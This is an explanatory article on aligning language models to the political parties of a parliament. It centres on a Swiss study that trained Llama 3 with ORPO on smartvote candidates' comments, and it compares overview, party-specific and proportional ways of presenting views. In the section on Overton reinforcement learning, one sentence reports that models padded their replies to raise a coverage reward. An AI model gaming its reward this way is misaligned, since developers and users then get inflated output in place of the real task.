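# Whose political views should an AI system represent? Aligning language models to one country's parliament

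## How a language model comes to voice political views

A language model is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them political questions. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that about four in ten used chatbots to look for information and 13% used them to get news. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a caucusai poll of 1,892 people in May, found that 15% of registered American voters planned to ask a chatbot for political information.

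A chatbot asked whether the government should raise a tax may favour one side, and it may give many other people much the same reply. Somebody therefore has to decide which political views a model voices. One proposal is to train the model on the positions of the parties in a country's parliament, so that it can state each party's position accurately, instead of seeking a single neutral stance. Researchers in Switzerland first tried this in 2024, using comments written by parliamentary candidates. How well it can work depends on where a model's political answers come from, and training shapes those answers in two stages.

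### The training text

Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. After each prediction, training makes the word that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody chooses political views for the model at this stage, but the collection may still favor some.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six data sets used to train three openly documented families of models. They used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every data set, with ratios from 1.66:1 to about 6.3:1. The classification missed left-leaning documents more often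 than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

They then gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting advice applications, which are websites that compare a voter's answers to policy questions with those of parties or candidates. They entered each statement 2,160 times, in varied wordings, to see whether a model consistently agreed or disagreed. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with the stances in their training text at 0.88 on average. In the one model family whose data is open at every stage, the correlation was already above 0.9 before any alignment. Each model's correlation is based on eight points, and Ceron and colleagues do not present it as proof of causation. But it suggests that a developer who makes no political choices will still release a model with a political leaning.

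### Alignment: example answers, preferences and charters

After the first stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The second stage, alignment, is further training that shapes what the model says and refuses to say, according to someone's preferences or principles. Developers have three main tools for alignment and often combine them.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to shape a model's answers. People or another model write example requests with good replies, and training makes those replies more probable. The examples can affect the political views a model expresses even when nobody intended them to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on two popular collections compiled mainly to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat holds real conversations with an older OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca holds machine-written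 tasks. They tracked how often the models' answers on topics such as immigration were supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request. Someone marks one answer as better, and training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. The older version first trains a separate scoring program to imitate the human judges, then rewards the language model for answers that score highly. A newer version, direct preference optimisation, needs no scoring program. For any answer *y*, let r(*y*) be the probability that the model gives *y* now, divided by the probability that it gave *y* before this training began. The method raises r(chosen)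 / r(rejected), averaged over the pairs.

A pair of answers can therefore teach a political position only if the two differ politically. In the widely used data sets they mostly differ in length, tone and style, and Bhatia and colleagues found that training on these data sets barely changed the stances the models had learned from example answers. They then built pairs for 9,453 requests, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was preferred. With the labels reversed, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because the method compares the model being trained with the starting model. Collecting answers on which the parties disagree would help in training a model to speak for several of them.

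The third tool is a charter, a written list of principles that a language model uses to score answers during training. Anthropic introduced the technique as Constitutional AI and calls its list a constitution. Because a model does the scoring, people contribute mainly by writing the principles. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that this moves decisions from the many people who supply preference data to the few who write the charter and instruct the scoring model. They trace Anthropic's first charter to Western liberal-democratic sources, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

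### Whose preferences

Each of these tools needs somebody to say what a good answer is. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, to write example answers and compare outputs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers usually had only one of them judge each comparison. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about doubtful cases, so the "human preferences" in the model were those of a small group working under OpenAI's guidance. The paper concludes that nobody can train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once", and suggests models that different groups could steer towards their own values.

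*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that averaging everybody's preferences, which developers often present as democratic, smooths over legitimate differences between people and groups.

Another obstacle is technical, because a model may express a different mixture of opinions from the one it was trained on. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers. They trained three models on mixtures ranging from 0% to 100% Democratic answers, in steps of ten percentage points, and did the same for pairs of groups that differ in education or religion. On questions covered in training, the models gave the larger group's answers more often than those answers appeared in the data. The size of the effect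 varied, but it appeared both when the models were trained only on example answers and after every sequence of further training the team tried. Having the models reason before answering removed much of the effect.

The team also tried to remove a leaning that a model had already acquired. A second round of training on balanced example answers removed it, but training on balanced preference pairs barely changed it. The questions were multiple choice and involved only two camps, so the size of the effect in a parliament with six or eight parties is unknown. But a developer who trains a model on speeches in proportion to seats cannot assume that its answers will follow the same proportions.

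### Three forms of pluralism

Political pluralism is the view that lasting disagreement among citizens is legitimate and that institutions should leave room for it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave three definitions of what this could mean for a language model, and later researchers have largely kept them.

Under *Overton pluralism*, a model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question and no others. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

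*Steerable pluralism* means that a model responds faithfully from a perspective it is instructed to take. The permitted perspectives, such as schools of thought, cultures or parties, form a set A. For a question *x* and a perspective *a* from A, the model's response M(*x*, *a*) must be consistent with *a* or follow from it.

Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population G does. If 70% of G would give answer *y* to question *x*, the model gives *y* in 70% of its replies. In symbols, P_M(*y* | *x*) = P_G(*y* | *x*) for every answer *y*.

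Ordinary alignment seems to work against this last form. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answer frequencies match and grows as they diverge. For one Llama 2 model, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 before alignment to 0.53 after it, and the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 to 0.55. Nearly every model they tested showed the same pattern. In 2024 they knew of no training method aimed at matching a population's answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) does aim at this, starting from data on people's values that give the spread of answers to every question.

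The definitions do not specify R, A and G, and choosing them is the political part of the task. A parliament could supply all three. The positions of the seated parties would be the reasonable answers, the parties would be the permitted perspectives, and each party's share of seats would give the proportions.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make this separation explicit in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey that runs to October 2026. For every project, they ask what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgments decide whether it has succeeded. A claim that a model is "pluralistic" can be tested only once both questions have answers. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 tied a form of pluralism to an identifiable group of real people clearly enough for them to classify. They found no eligible work that measured Overton pluralism country by country, which is roughly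 what a test of the parliamentary proposal would have to do.

### A parliament of 100 seats

A hypothetical example shows how much the designs differ. A parliament has 100 seats and three parties that disagree about a new tax on large inheritances. Party A has 50 seats and wants the tax. Party B has 30 and rejects any tax on inheritances. Party C has 20 and would accept the tax if income tax fell by the same amount. A user asks a chatbot whether the country should tax large inheritances.

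| Design | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | One answer that sets out the positions of A, B and C with their reasons |
| Steerable pluralism | The position of the party named in the request: for Party B, the case against the tax |
| Distributional pluralism | A single position: A's in 50% of conversations, B's in 30%, C's in 20% |
| Refusal | A notice that the chatbot does not discuss the question |
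| Single neutral answer | A middle course, such as a tax at half the rate that Party A wants |

The Overton answer gives a party with 20 seats as much room as a party with 50. Stating the seat numbers helps, but giving each party equal room also means that a party split can change the balance of the answer. Suppose Party B splits into two parties of 15 seats each, with the same tax policy. Opposition to the tax now fills two of four places instead of one of three, although nobody has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani warn of this effect wherever a system gives every perspective equal weight. The format can also lead to false balance, where a claim refuted by evidence is presented as one of several equally supported views. If Party B argues that no country has ever collected such a tax, the chatbot should report that Party B opposes the tax and that the argument is wrong. The chatbot may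 also start with a balanced answer and abandon it later in the conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can cover the full range of views across its users and still give in to each of them when they push back.

Steerable pluralism suits a user who wants to know what Party B thinks. It is little help to a user who names no party, because the definition covers only replies to a stated perspective. A supporter of Party B can also ask only for Party B's view and never see the other two parties' views, which is the echo chamber that Ziems and colleagues worry about.

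With distributional pluralism, two users who ask the same question may get different answers. The chance that both get the same party's position is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so 62% of such pairs get different positions, and neither user learns from the reply that the others exist. The proportions are right only across thousands of conversations, and even then they can be right while the model makes mistakes. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same option. A model that swaps the two groups still matches the overall figure of 50%. A chatbot could likewise produce the tax positions in exact proportion to the seats and still name the wrong party when someone asks who holds which.

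A refusal treats the three parties alike and nobody can misread it, but the user doesn't learn what any party wants. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) add in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that refusals can be one-sided if a chatbot declines questions that matter to one camp and answers those that matter to another.

The neutral answer fares worst here, at least when it is a compromise. A tax at half the rate is a fourth position, and no party with seats supports it. Fisher and colleagues, who take neutrality to mean favouring no viewpoint over another, argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are political positions too. Stating only a fact may not help either, because if the chatbot replies just that the country has no inheritance tax at present, some users will hear approval of the current law. Broad coverage may even conflict with measured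 neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites results by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth approximating, with the method chosen to fit the question.

Any scheme for giving a model political views, whether it starts from a parliament or from something else, has to settle four things:

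1. Which views does the model include? In the example, a party that won 4% of the vote and no seats does not exist.
2. In what proportion? Seats, votes, equal room for each party and an opinion poll on inheritance tax could give four different results.
3. Who decides? It may be a developer, a legislature, a court, a panel of citizens, or whoever happened to write the training data.
4. In what form does the model voice the views? The same three positions can reach the user side by side, on request, or one at a time by lot.

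## A Swiss model trained on the comments of parliamentary candidates

Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, trained a language model to answer policy questions as a member of whichever Swiss party the user names. The five researchers, from ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, wanted to correct two faults they had found in ChatGPT. First, it had a political leaning. When they had it fill in a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, 7 of the 12 candidates closest to its answers belonged to the Green Liberals, a party with 10 of the 200 seats in the lower house, or to the party's youth wing. Second, it kept this leaning when they told it to answer as a right-wing party, giving much the same progressive reply as it gave for the centre-left.

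### The parties and smartvote

The Swiss parliament has a lower house of 200 members, the National Council, and an upper house of 46. The four largest parties in the National Council share the government. After the 2023 election, the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) had 62 seats, the centre-left Social Democrats (SP) 41, The Centre (Die Mitte) 29 and the centre-right liberal FDP 28, according to International IDEA's *Parliament shifts to the right following federal elections* (2023). The Greens won 23 seats and the Green Liberals (GLP) 10, according to IFES's *Election for Nationalrat/Conseil National/Consiglio Nazionale (Swiss National Council)*. Four small parties hold the other seven. Among them are the Evangelical People's Party (EVP) and the Federal Democratic Union (EDU), which matter later because their candidates write so much. Each has two seats, according to IamExpat's *What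 are the Swiss election results and how will they affect expats?*.

The questionnaire belongs to smartvote, a voting advice application that the non-profit association Politools has run since 2003. According to its *Project & Team* page, smartvote has covered more than 350 elections. Before an election, political scientists draft a long version with 75 questions and a short one with 30, and candidates and voters then answer them. For the 2023 federal elections, Politools counted more than 2.1 million voting recommendations.

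Stammbach and colleagues say that 85% of candidates have a smartvote profile and that one voter in five consults the site, so they call their data representative of political preferences in Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Elections 2023* (2023), written before the vote, gave a lower figure for that year of some 4,000 candidates, or around 70% of those standing. Most candidates take part by either count, but those who don't may differ from the rest.

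### The comments

Candidates can add a comment to explain an answer, and these comments are the training data. Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich had already collected smartvote answers for *X-Stance* (2020), a dataset for teaching programs to recognise whether a text supports or opposes a proposal. Stammbach and colleagues used the same source to train a model to write such texts.

The dataset contains 102,736 comments from the elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023, excluding any shorter than five words. Each comes with up to 33 details about its author, from party and canton to favourite films. Most comments are about one sentence long. One candidate, commenting on whether the state should pay more towards health insurance premiums, wrote that it "must invest massively more in combating rising poverty". Another, writing in Italian about payments from rich cantons to poor ones, said that long-term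 abuse of solidarity does harm.

The training set holds 92,986 comments on 203 questions, or about 460 per question. About 75% are in German, 22% in French and 2% in Italian. The team held out 14 questions, seven for use during development and seven for the final test. All 14 came from the 2023 questionnaire and had not appeared in 2015 or 2019. This makes the test fair, because the model cannot repeat what a party's candidates wrote about the same question and has to infer what they would probably say from their comments on other questions. However, 14 questions is a small sample, and some may resemble questions in the training set.

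### Training on the difference between parties

Every request to the model follows one template, in which the model is a Swiss policy adviser who belongs to party P, replies in language L and is asked for an opinion on question Q. Suppose P is the Green Liberals, L is German and Q is whether the state should do more to promote equal opportunities in education. The preferred answer is a German comment on that question by a Green Liberal candidate. The rejected answer is a German comment on it by a candidate of another party, such as the SVP.

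The two answers address the same question in the same language, so they differ mainly in party. Ordinary preference data sets lack this political contrast. But the pairs are noisy. The Social Democrats and the Greens often want the same thing, and training may then make the model less likely to produce a comment that the named party would endorse. A candidate who disagrees with their own party also counts as representing that party.

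The team first tried direct preference optimisation and the older method with a separate scoring program, but the resulting models failed informal checks. They settled on odds ratio preference optimisation, or ORPO. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, had designed it to fix a weakness in supervised fine-tuning, which does nothing directly to make a bad answer less probable. When they trained a small model on only the preferred answers from a set of conversations, the rejected answers also became more probable, because both kinds of answer use similar language. Comments by two parties about schools share a vocabulary in the same way.

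ORPO therefore trains on the preferred answer and penalises the rejected one in a single step. It first needs a probability for a whole answer. For a request *x* and an answer *y* made of *m* words or word parts, it averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each word after the ones before it:

log P(*y* | *x*) = (1/*m*) · Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The averaging keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. ORPO then turns the probability into odds, which compare the chance of giving the answer with the chance of not giving it:

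odds(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*) / (1 − P(*y* | *x*))

Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

L = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

- L_SFT = −log P(preferred | *x*) is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It falls as the preferred comment becomes more probable.
- L_OR = −log σ(log OR) is the comparison. OR is the odds of the preferred comment divided by the odds of the rejected one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The whole term simplifies to log(1 + 1/OR), so it shrinks as the gap between the two comments grows.
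- λ sets how much the comparison counts. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models, and Stammbach and colleagues took over their settings.

Suppose the model gives the Green Liberal comment a probability of 0.2 and the SVP comment 0.1. The odds are 0.25 and 0.111, their ratio is 2.25, and L_OR is 0.37. If the two probabilities were swapped, L_OR would be 1.18 and the correction would be stronger. L_SFT in the original case is 1.61, so with λ at 0.1 the comparison contributes only about 2% of the loss. The model learns mostly by imitating candidates, with a small, continual push away from what the other parties' candidates wrote.

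The team applied ORPO to a compressed version of the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters. The method is cheap enough for a university group. Unlike direct preference optimisation, ORPO does not need a second copy of the starting model for comparison.

The trained model is a case of steerable pluralism, since it answers from the perspective of a party that the user names. To get an Overton answer, Stammbach and colleagues use a short program that prompts the model for each listed party's answer to the same question, then has GPT-4 summarize the answers.

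### What the tests measured

The team used the same template to compare four models: ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 without Swiss training, Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning on the comments, and Llama 3 after ORPO. These models are now old, so the size of ChatGPT's deficit in 2024 is weak evidence about current chatbots.

The team first tested whether each model's answers differed between parties at all. For each question, they compared the answers for every pair of parties using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that occur in both answers divided by the number that occur in either. Two answers of 20 different words each that share 8 of them score 8/32, or 0.25. The ORPO model averaged 0.24, about half the overlap of ChatGPT and of the untrained Llama. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the overlap was 30% lower than ChatGPT's. Low overlap does not show that the answers are accurate,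 since a model that invented a random position for each party would also have little overlap.

To measure how closely the model's answers resembled candidates' real comments, the team used the score introduced in *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). MAUVE compares two collections of texts and is meant to catch two errors, producing text that people would hardly ever write and failing to produce the variety that people do write. Another language model turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, and a clustering program uses these numbers to sort the texts into groups. This gives two histograms, P for the people and Q for the model. MAUVE then measures how far each histogram lies from a blend of the two, *w*P + (1 − *w*)Q, for many values of *w* between 0 and 1. The two distances are plotted against each other on a scale where smaller distances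 get higher values. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and it reaches 1 only if the two histograms match.

| Model | MAUVE, all 14 held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 without Swiss training | 0.08 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 with ORPO | 0.64 |

The gap between the last two rows is the most informative, because both models were trained on thousands of smartvote comments. ChatGPT was not, and Stammbach and colleagues concede that a model without this training has no information about what such comments look like. Part of ChatGPT's low score must come from writing two polite sentences where a candidate would write one blunt one. MAUVE compares whole collections, so it could fail to detect a model that swapped the SVP's answers with those of the Social Democrats.

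Only people who know the parties can catch that mistake, and the study had few of them. One Swiss annotator with a degree in political science reviewed 200 items, each containing a request, two answers from different models, and real comments from the party. The annotator chose the answer closer to those comments and to the party's known position, or marked both or neither as good. The annotator preferred the ORPO model's answers in around 60% of cases, and the other three models did about equally well against each other.

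To check the annotator, the researchers judged 40 items themselves, with help from the mayor of a Swiss city. They agreed on what a good answer would contain before looking at the models' answers. The annotator's agreement with this reference set was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.69 when the team ignored disagreements over answers of similar quality. On items where the annotator was sure of the party's position, agreement was 0.61 and the preference for the ORPO model was even stronger.

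The tests are better evidence for the ranking, with ORPO first, than for any claim about accuracy. A model that wins 60% of comparisons gave the better answer in those cases, but that answer may still be wrong. Stammbach and colleagues report no error rate for individual parties, and they write that their models hallucinate and should not be used commercially.

### Two summaries of one question

The paper's clearest evidence is an example in which the team asked both models whether the state should do more to promote equal educational opportunities, and had them answer for each of the four governing parties.

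| Party | ChatGPT 3.5 | Llama 3 with ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| SP | Yes; vouchers for tuition could help pupils from low-income families | Equal opportunities are the foundation of the state |
| The Centre | Yes; the same vouchers | Funding matters, but not only for low-income families |
| FDP | Yes; the same vouchers | Schools are the cantons' responsibility |
| SVP | Yes; the same vouchers | Promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution |

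Then they ran the loop with each model's answers. Here is what the summaries contained:

| From ChatGPT's answers | From the ORPO model's answers |
|---|---|
| A "broad consensus among major political parties" that the state should do more | Varied views across the political spectrum |
| Vouchers as a measure with wide support | Some parties want more state involvement from early education onwards |
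| Agreement on the reasons: equality and smaller social gaps | Others leave education mainly to the cantons, or want support for strong pupils as well as weak ones |
| Endorsement "across the political spectrum" | Some think present opportunities are sufficient and would focus on integration |

The summary on the left describes an agreement that did not exist. A reader would have no reason to doubt it, because it looks like the balanced overview that people ask for. The summarising model made no error, since every answer it received was yes. This is a serious problem for any developer who hopes to get an Overton answer by asking a chatbot to cover all sides. If the model cannot state each party's view separately, its overview will present its own leaning as a national consensus.

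The summary on the right is better but would still disappoint a voter. It refers only to "some parties" that want more from the state and "others" that point to the cantons, so the reader can't tell which parties these are or whether they hold 62 seats or two. Every party's name was available in the loop, so a stricter instruction to GPT-4 would probably fix this. The summary also ends by calling the debate a balance between national standards and local autonomy, though the SVP's answer suggests a sharper disagreement. The ORPO model's own answers are also thin. Most Social Democrats would accept its statement that equal opportunities are the foundation of the state, but the statement leaves open whether the state should do more.

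### Choices built into the data

Stammbach and colleagues did not set out to design a political settlement, but their data set contains one.

The views come from individual candidates rather than parties. If 4,000 participants were 70% of those standing in 2023, about 5,700 people competed for 246 seats, and more than nine in ten of them lost. A model trained on their comments therefore represents people who wanted to enter parliament, including many with no chance of doing so, and reflects what they were willing to write during a campaign. SwissCommunity notes that the answers candidates tick on smartvote sometimes differ from how they later vote, although Politools' president, Daniel Schwarz, says that random checks found the profiles in line with actual votes. Those checks covered the ticked answers, and nobody has checked the comments against votes in the same way.

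Candidates from some parties also write far more comments than those from others. The next table compares each party's share of all comments with its share of seats in 2023. It combines The Centre's comments with those of the CVP, its main predecessor, and leaves out the Young Greens, who have their own label and wrote another 3,595 comments.

| Party | Comments | Share of comments | Share of seats |
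|---|---|---|---|
| SVP | 6,780 | 6.6% | 31% |
| SP | 8,880 | 8.6% | 20.5% |
| The Centre, with CVP | 11,030 | 10.7% | 14.5% |
| FDP | 15,589 | 15.2% | 14% |
| Greens | 8,992 | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| GLP | 11,341 | 11.0% | 5% |
| EVP | 7,734 | 7.5% | 1% |
| EDU | 3,940 | 3.8% | 1% |

Candidates of the SVP, the largest party in the country, wrote less than those of the EVP, which has two seats. Because the comments span three elections, the comparison with one year's seats is rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap of this size. The model may represent the SVP's views less well because it was trained on fewer examples of them. The gap does not affect how often the model answers for the SVP, since the template always names a party. In the loop, the proportions depend on the list of parties that somebody types in, and each party on the list contributes one answer, whatever its size. The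 paper's example covers only the parties in government and leaves out the Greens, who have 23 seats.

The team included parties that operate "within the limits of the constitution" and said that whether a model should reproduce extremist parties' content without a disclaimer was outside their scope. Leaving that question open made little difference in Switzerland, but it would be one of the first questions to settle in Germany, where the law allows courts to act against parties they judge extremist.

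The positions also become outdated. The comments date from 2015 to 2023, and the model cannot distinguish a party's present view from one it held eight years earlier. The CVP is still among the ten most frequent labels in the data, although it became part of The Centre in 2021. Stammbach and colleagues say that how to bring such changes into a model is an open question. Retraining after each election is the natural answer, but smartvote also rewrites its questionnaire each time, which is why its *Frequently asked questions* advise against comparing candidates' profile charts across elections.

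Finally, a private association chooses the questions, so the data contain no party positions on topics that smartvote's political scientists did not ask about. Candidates help pay for the service. SwissCommunity reports that the Social Democrats in the city of Bern have objected that this endangers its independence and suggested federal funding instead. The researchers also needed the association's consent. They first signed a non-disclosure agreement and later published the data and code. They suggest newspaper interviews and party websites as further sources, which would reduce the dependence on smartvote and let people in other countries repeat the work.

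### Refuse, give an overview or declare a leaning

Stammbach and colleagues see three ways in which developers could deal with political bias:

1. The model always refuses to answer anything that could shape political beliefs.
2. The model always gives a broad overview of the issue.
3. The model openly speaks for an ideology. Either the provider is fully transparent about which one, or the user chooses it, or both.

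They do not pick one. Their work supports both the overview, through the loop, and the declared leaning, through the party named in the template. They also say plainly that they do not want chatbots to act as echo chambers or change people's votes, which is in tension with letting users choose an ideology. The overview avoids the echo chamber, but the education example shows that it is only as good as the separate party answers it is built from, so a developer who wants option 2 has to solve most of option 3 first.

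Switzerland's own national model later took a different course, with a charter of values, the Swiss AI Charter, in place of party positions.

### Which parties are harder to imitate

A few months before Stammbach and colleagues presented their paper in November 2024, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, trained a separate version of a Llama chat model on each party group's speeches in the European Parliament. They then gave the models the questionnaire from EUandI, a voting advice application for European elections, and found that the models had moved substantially towards their parties' positions. The Swiss study differs in putting all of one country's parties into a single model and in training on the contrast between them.

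Neither result shows whether such training works equally well for every party. Another group at ETH Zurich, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), has since studied this with smartvote data in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*. They took three candidates from each of six Swiss parties and trained a separate model on each candidate's yes-or-no answers to 48 questions from 2023, then tested it on 12 others. They scored the models with F1, which penalises both false yeses and false noes. A perfect record scores 100, and random guessing scores 50.

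With the Swiss study's settings, ORPO scored between 23 and 44 here, depending on the base model, which is worse than chance. Supervised fine-tuning scored 61 to 68. The best method added reinforcement learning and scored 65 to 71. The model wrote out its reasoning several times for each question, and training made the attempts that ended in the candidate's real answer more likely. These results don't refute Stammbach and colleagues, who had some 93,000 written comments, while Berdoz and colleagues had 48 answers per person. But they suggest that ORPO's success depended on having that much text, and that using the same method for a country with less data may produce a model that misstates people's positions.

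Berdoz and colleagues also found that the models matched left-wing candidates clearly better than those of the centre and right. To test whether the base model's own leaning caused this, they reversed every answer, which turns a right-wing profile into a roughly left-wing one, and trained the models again. The right-wing candidates' scores improved but stayed below the left's original scores, and the left's scores fell to about the right's original level. The base model's leaning is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Left-wing profiles may also be easier to predict from a questionnaire, but the sample had only 18 people, so this needs further study.

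On average, the models of right-wing candidates were to the left of the real candidates, and the models of left-wing and centrist candidates were to the right of the real ones. If a model for all parties in a parliament has the same tendency, each party will sound somewhat more moderate than it is, and the parliament will seem less divided.

In *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) collected 447,778 speeches from the British parliament between 2015 and 2022 and fine-tuned five small models to write speeches for a given party, topic and house. The parties' shares were very unequal, with the Conservatives giving 59% of the speeches and Labour 24%. To keep training stable, the team dropped every affiliation with fewer than 1,000 speeches, leaving 11 of 28. Three of the 11 are non-party groups, such as the bishops in the House of Lords. The cutoff works like an electoral threshold,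 except that it applies to members who already had seats and no legislature chose it.

To measure imitation, they averaged the numerical representations of each party's real speeches and calculated how close the generated speeches came to that average, with 1 as the maximum. Fine-tuning improved this score in four of the five models. Across the five, the small parties that survived the cut did about as well as the large ones:

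| Affiliation | Average closeness to the party's real speeches |
|---|---|
| Democratic Unionist Party | 0.600 |
| Scottish National Party | 0.594 |
| Labour | 0.593 |
| Green Party | 0.576 |
| Plaid Cymru | 0.571 |
| Liberal Democrats | 0.568 |
| Conservative | 0.551 |

The Conservatives come last despite having by far the most data. Koniaris and colleagues conclude that a party's coherence matters as well as the amount of text, and that a small party that returns to the same themes is easier to recognise than a governing party that must speak about everything. This is encouraging for small parties in general and for the Swiss SVP, whose candidates wrote few comments.

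But a speech could score high for sounding like the Green Party even if it supported a policy the Greens reject. No human judged the speeches, and the team did not check facts. One sample speech, for a Conservative in 2018, says that 70 years have passed since the atomic bombs fell on Japan, when it was 73. Using a single Swiss annotator has its limits, but that person at least knew what the parties stood for.

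### One model that gives every view

The Swiss approach needs one request per party and a second model to write the summary. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models that each list all the perspectives on a question and summarise them in one reply, without being instructed to.

Each question in the data has a reference list of at least five perspectives. During training, the model writes several replies, and a program compares the perspectives in each reply with the list. A perspective in the reply matches one on the list only if each is the other's closest counterpart, so one vague sentence cannot count as three views. The reward is mainly the share of listed perspectives that the reply covers, plus a smaller amount for avoiding repetition and keeping to the format. Without the reward for avoiding repetition,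 the models padded their replies to raise their coverage.

On held-out questions from the same data, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 47.2 out of 100 for coverage. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when explicitly asked for many perspectives, as did a system like the Swiss one, in which several specialised models answer and another summarises. On a separate benchmark that the models had not been trained for, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead overall, with 0.441 against 0.428. On that benchmark's political questions, a trained model with only 3 billion parameters scored highest, with 0.387 against 0.376 for GPT-5.4. The training therefore carries over to politics, but the advantage becomes small.

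The reference lists are the weak point for representation. A language model, rather than elected representatives, wrote the perspectives, and people reviewed them afterwards. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may favour the values of majority groups. A developer could replace the lists with party positions, such as the smartvote comments, and train a model to cover a whole parliament in one reply.

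That developer would have to decide how much weight to give each party. The reward used by Fu and colleagues weights all perspectives equally. In the National Council, where ten parties have seats, a reply that covered only the four largest would receive 40% of the coverage reward, which would encourage the model to add the EVP and the Ticino League. If parties were weighted by their seats instead, the same reply would receive 80%, and a model could learn to rarely mention the small parties.

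## The argument for taking a parliament as the standard, and the objections

Whether to weight parties equally or by seats is worth arguing over only if a parliament is a good standard to begin with. The case for it consists of four claims:

1. Citizens disagree about politics for good reasons and will go on disagreeing.
2. No answer to a contested question is neutral in everybody's eyes.
3. The company that develops a model has no mandate to choose among its users' political views.
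4. Elected parties do have a mandate. Their positions are public, and voters can renew or withdraw their support at the next election.

The conclusion is that a model should take the political views it voices from the parties in parliament. All four claims are plausible. The main difficulty is in the last step, because a mandate to make laws does not obviously extend to deciding which opinions people hear.

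### Disagreement without a neutral answer

The best-known defence of the first claim is *Political Liberalism* (1993) by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked why informed and honest people who want to cooperate still reach different conclusions, and pointed to ordinary obstacles he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence conflicts, and people who agree on what matters weigh it differently. Concepts such as fairness are vague in borderline cases, and people's experiences affect how they apply them. Two voters may agree on how much an inheritance tax would raise but disagree about the tax, because one cares more about an equal start in life and the other about parents' wish to leave their house to their children. Rawls concluded that such disagreement is the normal result of free institutions and that only oppressive state power could end it.

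Rawls was writing mainly about religions and moral worldviews, though, and hoped that people divided by these could agree on principles of justice for their shared institutions. But disputes over taxes or asylum are often about justice itself. The parliamentary argument therefore needs the broader view of Jeremy Waldron, who argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people differ about justice as persistently as about religion. Rawls also limited his point to reasonable views. He did not count a doctrine as reasonable if it denied other citizens equal standing, but a party with such a doctrine can still win seats.

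In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied Rawls's point to AI. He argued that even someone who had found the true morality could not convince everyone else of it by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reject it. He concluded that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs regard as fair. On this view, the question is who may choose an AI's values, rather than which values are right.

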